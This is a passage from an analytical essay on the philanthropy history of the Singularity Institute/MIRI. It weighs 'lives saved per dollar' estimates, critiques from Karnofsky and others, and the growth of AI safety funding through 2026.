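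If Muehlhauser was right, the Institute was short of competent management when Salamon gave her talk, and for the next two years an extra dollar probably did less than the average dollar. Yudkowsky later said he hadn't meant to blame everything on money. He had known he couldn't run the organisation himself, and the people he hoped would run it hadn't managed to either. Another commenter, who had watched several small charities go through the same thing, said it often takes them years to become professional.

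Karnofsky advised donors who cared about existential risk to put their money in a fund reserved for that cause and wait for a better organisation. He rejected the argument that they should support the Institute because it was the only group working on an important problem. Muehlhauser preferred reforming the Institute to starting again, because it already had donors and staff and had learned hard lessons. By these two accounts, a donor to the Institute in 2012 was betting mainly on Muehlhauser. Karnofsky had a good impression of him but thought he was too new to judge.

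### If the work made things worse

Karnofsky thought the Institute's work would most likely have no effect. But if it did affect the risk of extinction, he expected it to raise that risk by encouraging people to build agents instead of tools, which he considered safer.

If the chance of preventing a catastrophe is 7 percent, as Salamon estimated, only a chance of causing one above 7 percent would outweigh the benefit. But if a donor cuts her 30 percent to 0.3 percent, the chance of preventing a catastrophe falls to 0.07 percent, and a 1 in 1,400 chance of causing one cancels the benefit. If the chance of causing one is 1 in 1,000, the donor should expect about one death for every $29 given. The 0.3 percent figure, which gave $12.50 per life saved, is therefore a cautious estimate only if somebody can rule out quite small chances of harm.

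The Institute might cause harm by building an AI that it wrongly believed to be safe. Its research might also help someone less careful, or its warnings might attract ambitious people to the field. Amodei, who was on Karnofsky's call with Tallinn, thought the comparison to defusing a bomb might be wrong, and that the steps people associated with defusing it might be the most likely to set it off.

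Salamon's defenders could reply that harm, like help, counts only if it makes a difference. On her slide, the world has a 46 percent chance of ending without current work. If the Institute had a 2 percent chance of building a deadly AI, independently of what others did, somebody else would have built one anyway in nearly half of those cases. The added risk would then be about 1.1 percentage points. But people alive at the time would still lose years of life if the catastrophe came sooner.

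In a 2013 LessWrong discussion, one commenter argued that anyone afraid of MIRI's AI should be even more afraid of everyone else's, since MIRI at least knew the danger. Another pointed out that you can invent a disaster for any charity, such as a child saved from malaria growing up to turn the disease into a weapon. But nobody has a reason to expect that of a particular child, whereas MIRI's own staff thought that publishing the wrong idea could be dangerous. The first argument is better, although it covers only the AI that MIRI might build and not the research it might share with others.

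### Was there a better way to spend it on AI?

A donor convinced that AI safety was the best cause still had to ask whether the Institute was the best place to give. In the comments on its summer 2011 appeal, Steinhardt compared a 0.1 percent chance of cutting the risk by 90 percent with a 30 percent chance of cutting it by 10 percent through mainstream AI research. The first lowers the expected risk by 0.09 percent and the second by 3 percent, about 33 times as much.

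If the risk is 46 percent, as on Salamon's slide, the long shot saves about 2.9 million expected lives and the modest plan about 97 million. The long shot would be more cost-effective than VillageReach even if it cost $1.5 billion, but that is no reason to choose it over the modest plan, which saves about 33 times as many expected lives.

The comparison leaves out what each plan costs. Universities and companies already spent far more on AI than the Institute did, so an extra dollar given to them may have changed less. If the modest plan needs more than 33 times as much money as the long shot, the long shot has the higher expected value per dollar. Cost matters less to a student choosing a career, since either plan takes one working life.

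The result also depends almost entirely on the long shot's 0.1 percent chance of success. On Salamon's slide, the chance that current work supplies successful safeguards is 40 percent of 30 percent, or 12 percent. If the long shot's chance were 12 percent, it would lower the risk by 10.8 percent, more than three times as much as the modest plan. The two plans are equal when that chance is 3.3 percent. Steinhardt's example shows that a small, likely improvement can be worth more than a slim chance of solving everything, but a donor can't use it to decide which probability to believe.

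### Hurford's case for waiting

Peter Wildeford, then called Peter Hurford, had promised in 2011 to give to the Institute if it saved eight lives per dollar. Two years later he decided against it. He agreed that the far future mattered most and that people could influence it, but he didn't think they could do so reliably. He argued that donors to an unproven cause have to rely on common sense and rough calculations, which both have a bad record even where someone can check the results. He planned to go back to giving to GiveWell's recommended charities, except where a donation would help him learn more about what works.

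This is incomplete as an argument about expected value. A gift can have a high expected value even if nobody can prove that it worked, and no donor will ever get proof that research prevents extinction. But the exception for learning makes the rule more reasonable, because it would allow, for example, a gift for one specific paper with a date by which the donor could see whether it existed. The Institute's 2010 campaign had offered something like this, and several of the papers came out very late or not at all. Someone who had given $1,000 for one would have learned quite cheaply that the Institute found it hard to turn money into research. A donor could not have learned this about the marginal dollar from a slide.

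### What the early work did

By 2026, the best evidence that the Institute had made a difference was the people it had persuaded. Tallinn said in 2011 that it was the first group to make him aware of the problem, and that AI developers who knew about safety could often trace their awareness to the Institute. Effective Altruism Global (2018) described him as having used his reputation and his own money to support research on existential risk. Whatever part of the donations before 2011 helped convince Tallinn probably mattered more than almost all the rest.

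But persuading people about AI also made some of them want to build it. The founders of DeepMind met Thiel through the 2010 Summit, and he became one of their first investors. Tallinn invested early too. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up the arrival of general AI. He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested, helped DeepMind raise money and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was partly teasing a critic, and these companies might have found money and motivation elsewhere. But if he was even partly right, the Institute's largest effect may have been to speed up the development it feared. Tallinn had argued that the Institute's work would at least make it more likely that careful people built AI first, and several founders of these companies did take the danger seriously. People still disagree about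 whether that makes up for the lost time.

The Institute's technical work is easier to judge, and here Karnofsky looks mostly right. Companies built their most capable systems by training them on huge amounts of text, with no visible use of the Institute's mathematics of Friendly AI. MIRI reported in 2020 that the research programme it had begun three years earlier had largely failed, and in 2024 it made public communication and policy its priority. On tools and agents, both sides were partly right. The first widely used systems mainly answered questions, as Karnofsky had expected. Developers then turned them into agents, often with a simple program that repeatedly prompts the system for its next step and carries it out, which is close to what Tallinn had described.

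Steinhardt's mainstream route has produced more. In 2017 Christiano, Amodei and others published a way of training AI on people's judgements of its behaviour, and companies later used it to make chatbots more helpful and less offensive. The two routes weren't entirely separate, though. According to notes of a conversation published by Open Philanthropy (2013), Christiano was developing mathematical work that had come out of a MIRI workshop the year before. Some critics think the training method mainly made AI easier to sell, so it could count for or against the mainstream route.

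Nobody can yet say whether Salamon's 30 percent was too high. The estimate applies to a future in which AI would have killed everyone if safeguards had not stopped it, and in 2026 people were still arguing about whether AI was that dangerous and whether any safeguards would hold.

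## Did the calculations change where effective altruists gave?

Most effective altruists kept giving to health charities, though anyone who fully believed that the Singularity Institute saved eight lives per dollar should have stopped. Donations to the Institute doubled between 2010 and 2015, but donations to GiveWell's recommended charities grew far faster. A few rich people supplied much of the Institute's money.

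### Where the Institute's money came from

Thiel, the Institute's most important backer, had been giving for almost four years when Salamon gave her talk. According to Timelines, he matched $100,000 of other people's gifts in a campaign that ran from December 2005 to February 2006. *SIAI* (2011), a LessWrong post by an outsider who read the Institute's tax filings, dates the first big rise in donations to 2006. In 2007, Thiel gave $125,000, Robert Zahra gave $123,000 and Brian Cartmell gave $75,000. The outsider had expected many small gifts from futurism enthusiasts and was surprised by how much the Institute relied on large ones.

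For later years, ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* lists the donations in the Institute's tax filings. The table compares them with GiveWell's "money moved", the donations GiveWell is confident that people made because of its recommendations. GiveWell counted $3.0 million in money moved for 2007 to 2010 combined.

| Year | Donations to the Institute | GiveWell's money moved | Ratio |
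|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $0.76 million | | |
| 2011 | $0.66 million | $5.2 million | 8 |
| 2012 | $1.01 million | $8.6 million | 9 |
| 2013 | $1.33 million | $17.4 million | 13 |
| 2014 | $1.24 million | $28.2 million | 23 |
| 2015 | $1.58 million | $110.1 million | 70 |

Donations to the Institute fell by 12 percent in 2011, when readers were debating the eight-lives estimate underneath its summer appeal. GiveWell's jump in 2015 came mostly from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, which gave $70.4 million. Without that money, GiveWell's charities still received about 25 times as much as the Institute.

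The comparison is rough, because many of GiveWell's donors had nothing to do with effective altruism, and people worried about AI could also give to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. But the ratio rose every year, and it should have fallen if the calculations had persuaded a large part of the movement.

A few people also account for much of the Institute's growth. MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014) breaks down its income for the year from March 2013. Jed McCaleb, who created the Ripple payment network, gave $525,000 in its cryptocurrency. Thiel gave $250,000 and Tallinn $100,000. All other individual gifts, including employers' matching donations, came to $690,000. The three men gave 56 percent of the total, excluding small sums and gifts in kind.

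In 2014 the Thiel Foundation gave MIRI about $250,000, a fifth of the year's donations. MIRI's *2014 review* (2015) reports that the foundation put up $100,000 of this to match other people's gifts and gave the rest outright. Tallinn, Edwin Evans and Rick Schwall together matched another $200,000 that summer.

Thiel stopped giving in 2015, yet donations to MIRI grew by 28 percent, according to its *2015 in review* (2016). New funders made up for the loss of his donations. An anonymous funder gave $219,000, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2014 to reduce risks from powerful technologies, gave $166,943. At least $137,023 came from Raising for Effective Giving, which persuades professional poker players to donate, and the affiliated Effective Altruism Foundation. Together these sources supplied a third of the year's donations.

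The donations from poker players are the clearest case in those years of an effective altruist organisation steering donors to MIRI. MIRI put the group's contribution at nearly $200,000, including gifts that people made directly on the group's advice. Even this higher figure was only an eighth of MIRI's donations that year. Poker players work out expected values for a living, so they may have found this kind of argument unusually natural.

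MIRI also gave up matching in 2015 and set a series of fundraising targets instead. MIRI (2015) reported raising $631,957 from 263 donors that summer, an average of about $2,400 each. Its summer campaigns over the previous five years had averaged about $340,000, according to MIRI's *End-of-the-year fundraiser and grant successes* (2016). Donors evidently didn't need a matching offer to give, although AI risk was much better known by then.

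### What donors said had persuaded them

MIRI asked nearly everyone who gave more than $3,000 in 2013 why they had donated and how they had first found the organisation. About 35 people answered. Nearly all thought its mission was highly important, and about half also mentioned its new focus on technical research. Twenty-one had found MIRI through Yudkowsky's posts on Overcoming Bias or LessWrong, and another four through his Harry Potter fan fiction.

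Someone who thinks a mission is highly important may or may not have accepted an expected-value argument for it. A person can decide, without calculating an expected value, that human extinction would be terrible and that few people are working to prevent it. MIRI reported no donor who cited a number of lives or a probability of success.

In MIRI's *Donor Story #1* (2014), one anonymous donor explained that discussions on LessWrong had convinced them that unsafe AI was a more pressing problem than their earlier concerns. They then had only to decide where to help. Karnofsky's 2012 criticisms of the Institute increased the donor's trust in it, because the criticisms seemed plainly mistaken and Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky had rejected them for much the same reasons as the donor had. The donor reasoned that if intelligent people kept misunderstanding the problem, an organisation that understood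 it was rare and worth supporting.

This donor worried about being biased, since nearly everything they knew about the subject had come from Yudkowsky, and spent four months checking before giving. A matching campaign then prompted the donation. The donor argued from the importance of the problem and the shortage of people working on it, and never estimated what a dollar would achieve.

The outsider who read the tax filings was closer to the expected-value argument, and wrote of grappling with the "utility implications" of existential risk. But the accounts changed this person's mind. They showed that the Institute lived within its means, had cut its officers' pay while adding programmes, and ran a conference that paid for itself. The outsider decided to give more than originally pledged, subject to negotiations at home. The accounts are evidence that the Institute was careful with money,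 which a donor needs to know, but they don't show whether its research made a difference.

One regular donor reported giving 26 percent of gross income. That shows how seriously some supporters took the cause, but not which argument persuaded them. The best-documented case of someone whose decision depended on the figure itself is Wildeford, who promised in 2011 to give to the Institute if the claim of eight lives saved per dollar was true. He looked into it and decided not to give.

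MIRI found it very difficult to win donors who hadn't already spent a long time around effective altruism, LessWrong or discussions of existential risk, so it usually directed new contacts to those communities instead of asking them for money straight away. On this account, people became donors gradually, through months of reading and argument, and a calculation was at most one step in that process.

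Survey data also can't isolate the calculation's effect on giving. LessWrong readers were more likely than most people to have heard the estimate of eight lives per dollar, but they had also read Yudkowsky's arguments that AI was dangerous, and many already worked with computers. If they gave more to MIRI, any of these could be the reason. Separating them would have required showing the calculation to some readers and not others, then comparing what they gave.

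For most of the period when the calculations circulated, effective altruist groups mostly directed newcomers to causes other than AI safety, such as providing mosquito nets. Members of Giving What We Can originally pledged 10 percent of their income to help people in developing countries, and the group only opened the pledge to every cause in 2014. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good, gave more support to work on existential risk but didn't put AI at the top of its list until around 2016. Global poverty was also the most popular cause in the 2014 survey of effective altruists.

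### How GiveWell changed its mind

In June 2010, Karnofsky thought that the risks from AI deserved serious discussion but that the Institute wasn't a strong opportunity for donors. In August he explained what would have to be true for him to recommend a charity of this kind. He accepted that, for someone who cares only about total welfare, even a small cut in existential risk could do more good than the best health charity. But he wrote in the comments on GiveWell's blog that he saw "an enormous gulf" between that idea and supporting the existing charities. He had discussed many proposals and wasn't convinced that any helped humanity survive more than everyday good works did by making people richer and more capable.

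He was also bothered that the arguments would sound just as good whatever the facts about the world, the project or the people running it. This is a fair complaint about the astronomical version, since with 10⁵² lives at stake almost any project with some chance of helping looks excellent. He didn't object to small probabilities as such, and said he would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the numbers.

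In January 2012 a reader asked Karnofsky whether he still held the same position, and he said he did. He published his long critique in May. But when he met Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky in January 2014, he said that "existential risks are a great opportunity" because they received far too little funding. Yudkowsky asked how much money he would need to control before he started funding work on dangers such as AI and bioterrorism. Karnofsky answered that he would need less than Good Ventures had.

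Neglectedness had moved him, meaning how little money and attention a problem gets relative to its importance. He complained that *Astronomical Waste* had skipped this question, and he thought many arguments for the cause were "right for the wrong reasons". In the summary MIRI published, all three men also denied that multiplying enormous payoffs by small probabilities was the best way to choose.

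They discussed an alternative for a funder torn between several views of the world: give each view a share of the budget in proportion to how likely it is to be right. Suppose a funder has $100 million and sees a 10 percent chance that AI safety saves eight lives per dollar, and a 90 percent chance that it saves none. Mosquito nets save a life for $3,500. By expected value, AI safety saves 0.8 lives per dollar and nets save 0.0003, so AI safety should get everything. If each view gets its share, AI safety gets $10 million. It would still get $10 million if the first view's estimate were 10³² lives per dollar, because its share depends only on how likely that view is to be right.

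The participants thought every explicit rule of this kind had problems. One problem is that the shares depend on how finely the funder divides up the views. But in 2016 Karnofsky publicly defended a similar policy of dividing a funder's money among several worldviews, which helps explain how the same foundation could pay for both mosquito nets and AI safety.

By then GiveWell and Good Ventures had a joint project, Open Philanthropy, to look for giving opportunities beyond GiveWell's usual charities. It was still small. According to GiveWell, its staff advised Good Ventures on $6.4 million of these grants in 2015, across all causes. One of the first grants for AI risk was about $1.2 million to the Future of Life Institute, which was running a competition for research grants. Open Philanthropy said it contributed because the competition had attracted more good proposals than it could fund.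 In 2011 GiveWell had asked the Singularity Institute whether it could use more money, and had come away thinking it had no pressing need.

In May 2016 Karnofsky announced that AI risk would become a major priority. He estimated at least a 10 percent chance that "transformative" AI, with effects comparable to those of the industrial revolution, would be developed within 20 years. He also argued that few funders were working on the risks and that useful work was available. The first grant to MIRI followed that August.

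| Grant to MIRI | Amount | Stated basis |
|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | $500,000 | "Multiple reasons", despite "strong reservations" about the research |
| October 2017 | $3.75 million over three years | A very positive outside review of one paper, and less danger of seeming to endorse MIRI's whole approach |
| February 2019 | $2.1 million over two years | A committee chose the amount |
| February 2020 | $7.7 million over two years | The same committee chose the amount |

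According to Timelines, Open Philanthropy made a large grant to MIRI partly because a paper on how to assign sensible probabilities to unproved mathematical statements impressed a reviewer in 2017. Open Philanthropy had also made other grants in the field by then, so it thought people were less likely to read too much into a large one to MIRI.

None of this is a lives-per-dollar calculation. By Salamon's estimate, $500,000 would have saved an expected 4 million lives. If Open Philanthropy had believed that, it would have had little need to consider how a bigger grant might look. The size of the stakes still mattered, because Open Philanthropy chose its causes by their importance, neglectedness and tractability (how much progress extra work would bring), and a danger to humanity's whole future scores very high on importance. Karnofsky had stopped arguing that the stakes alone settled whether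 to fund AI safety, but they were part of why Open Philanthropy considered it.

### Musk's $10 million

The largest new sum in 2015 came from Elon Musk, who promised the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. He made the promise soon after the institute's January conference in Puerto Rico, where AI researchers from universities and companies met people who had worried about AI risk for years. About 300 teams applied for the money, and in July the institute awarded roughly $7 million to 37 of them.

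Musk had recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter in August 2014, a few weeks after it came out, and said AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. This is more direct evidence of what prompted a donation than exists for most of the Institute's supporters. It is also hard to interpret, because the book includes an estimate that at least 10⁵⁸ human lives might be possible in the future, but most of it is about how a very intelligent machine might behave and why people would find it hard to control. Musk's public remarks were about the danger.

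His programme also spread the money much more widely than donors in 2009 could have done. MIRI received or administered three of the grants, about a twentieth of the $7 million: $250,000 over three years for its mathematical research; $49,310 for AI Impacts, a forecasting project it supported; and $36,750 for a study of how a computer proof system can reason about itself. Most of the rest went to academic researchers, which was close to the mainstream route Steinhardt had recommended in 2011. So even a donor who had come to share the Institute's fears could choose to fund work elsewhere.

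### Models that allow for a growing field

The old calculations needed updating as more people entered the field, because the hundredth researcher probably adds less than the first. In 2015 the Global Priorities Project, a research group in Oxford, published a calculator that tried to allow for this. Users entered their own estimates of the danger, the field's eventual size, and how much a bigger field would help. The following year, the blogger Michael Dickens built a model for comparing causes that combined rough estimates of this kind with a sceptical prior, much as Karnofsky had recommended.

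A simple way to represent diminishing returns is to assume that each doubling of total spending removes the same amount of risk. If a doubling lowers the chance of extinction by $d$, and the field has spent $C$ dollars in total, then one more dollar saves

$$\frac{d \times N}{C \times \ln 2}$$

expected lives, where $N$ is again the number of lives at stake. Suppose AI has a 10 percent chance of killing 7 billion people, and doubling the spending removes a tenth of that risk, so that $d$ is one percentage point.

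| Total spending by the field | Lives saved by the next dollar | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 10 | $0.10 |
| $100 million | 1 | $1 |
| $1 billion | 0.1 | $10 |
| $10 billion | 0.01 | $100 |

With these inputs, Salamon's eight lives per dollar is about right for a very small field and much too high for a large one. AI safety would be a better use of the next dollar than a charity that saves a life for $3,500 until total spending reached about $350 billion. But nobody knows how much risk a doubling removes. If it is a thousandth instead of a tenth, every cost in the table is 100 times higher, and AI safety falls behind the charity once spending reaches $3.5 billion. The model represents how returns change with spending more carefully than Salamon's slide does, but it has the same weakness, because the answer still depends on a guess about whether the research works.

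From 2010 to 2015 the Institute spent $6.2 million, according to its tax filings. At the estimated eight lives per dollar, that would have saved 50 million expected lives and lowered the chance of extinction by 0.7 percentage points. This result is hard to reconcile with the reservations Open Philanthropy had in 2016 about the Institute's research, unless the Institute did most of its good by drawing attention to AI risk.

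From 2010 to the end of 2024, the Institute alone spent $53 million, nearly all of the $60 million implied by Salamon's calculation. If the field ends up spending $1 billion for her 7 percent chance of success, her average falls to about half a life saved per dollar, or $2 per life. That is 16 times worse than the figure people remembered, but for anyone who accepts the 7 percent, it is still far cheaper than saving a life through a health charity.

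### Funding in 2025 and 2026

Nobody publishes an audited total for AI safety philanthropy, but individual organisations now receive far more than the whole field did in 2009. The Future of Life Institute received $45.2 million from donors in a single year, according to its *2025 Audited Financial Statements*. METR, which tests what advanced AI systems can do, had revenue of $13.6 million in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*.

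MIRI's income has been much less steady. It received $25.8 million in donations in 2021 and only $596,000 in 2024, less than in 2010 even before adjusting for inflation. It had been spending its reserves and hadn't run a fundraiser since 2019. In its next fundraiser, in December 2025, about 350 donors gave $1.8 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund added $1.6 million in matching money. The list of supporters included Evans, who had matched donations with Tallinn in the winter of 2010.

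An anonymous donor then gave $2.9 million, and Moskovitz gave $10 million, more than five times as much as the 350 December donors combined. MIRI's announcement, *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), thanks Moskovitz but doesn't give his reasons.

The largest institutional funders explain how they choose, and they rarely mention lives per dollar. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, still looks for causes that are important, neglected and tractable. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gets most of its money from Tallinn, uses a method closer to the early calculations. Each of its advisers estimates the value of giving each applicant another dollar, and how that value falls as the applicant gets more. Software then simulates distributing the money, sending each next dollar where an adviser thinks it would do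 the most good.

This is expected-value reasoning about the marginal dollar, but it doesn't use the unit that made the 2009 version famous. An adviser only has to judge whether one AI safety group would use the money better than another, which is easier than comparing AI safety with mosquito nets. The donor has already made that harder comparison by deciding how much to give to existential risk.

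### What made the money grow?

Progress in AI can explain why funding rose across the field. Donors in 2009 had to imagine a machine that could outthink people, but by 2026 they were using AI at work that did some things better than any person. Progress doesn't explain MIRI's finances very well, because donations to MIRI fell by 98 percent between 2021 and 2024, just as chatbots were drawing the attention of governments and newspapers to AI risk.

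The price of cryptocurrency fits the pattern of MIRI's donations better. Two cryptocurrency gifts, one of $15.6 million and one of $4.4 million from Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, made up more than three-quarters of MIRI's donations in 2021. McCaleb's 2013 gift was also in cryptocurrency. MIRI blamed a weak market for some of the shortfall in its 2025 campaign, as it had in 2019. Several young, technically minded people who read the same blogs as MIRI's staff became very rich very quickly, for reasons unrelated to the arguments in charity evaluators' reports or conference talks.

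Still, somebody had to bring AI safety to rich donors' attention. MIRI cut back its outreach in 2014, but public interest soared anyway. MIRI attributed this mostly to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, warnings from Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking, and the work of two new organisations. But MIRI had helped Bostrom with the book, and Tallinn, a founder of one of the new organisations, the Future of Life Institute, had learned about the problem from MIRI. Timelines also reports a claim that the Singularity Summit played "a key causal role" in getting another of its founders, the physicist Max Tegmark, interested.

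The same few people also connected MIRI to its later funders. Amodei and Steinhardt joined Karnofsky when he met MIRI in October 2013 to discuss its strategy. Muehlhauser left MIRI in 2015 to work for Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky argued with MIRI's supporters for six years before he recommended a grant to it, which suggests that long acquaintance led to the grant, rather than the original calculations.

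Because of these links, the calculations could have had a larger effect than the donations they directly produced. From 2010 to 2013 people gave the Institute about $3.8 million. If lives-per-dollar arguments were decisive for a tenth of that, which is a guess and perhaps a generous one, they raised about $380,000, far less than Musk's $10 million. But if that money helped keep the Institute going while it was persuading people like Tallinn and Tegmark, donors who had taken a rough calculation seriously deserve some of the credit for the later millions. Thiel might equally have provided the money if they hadn't, in which case their gifts changed almost nothing.
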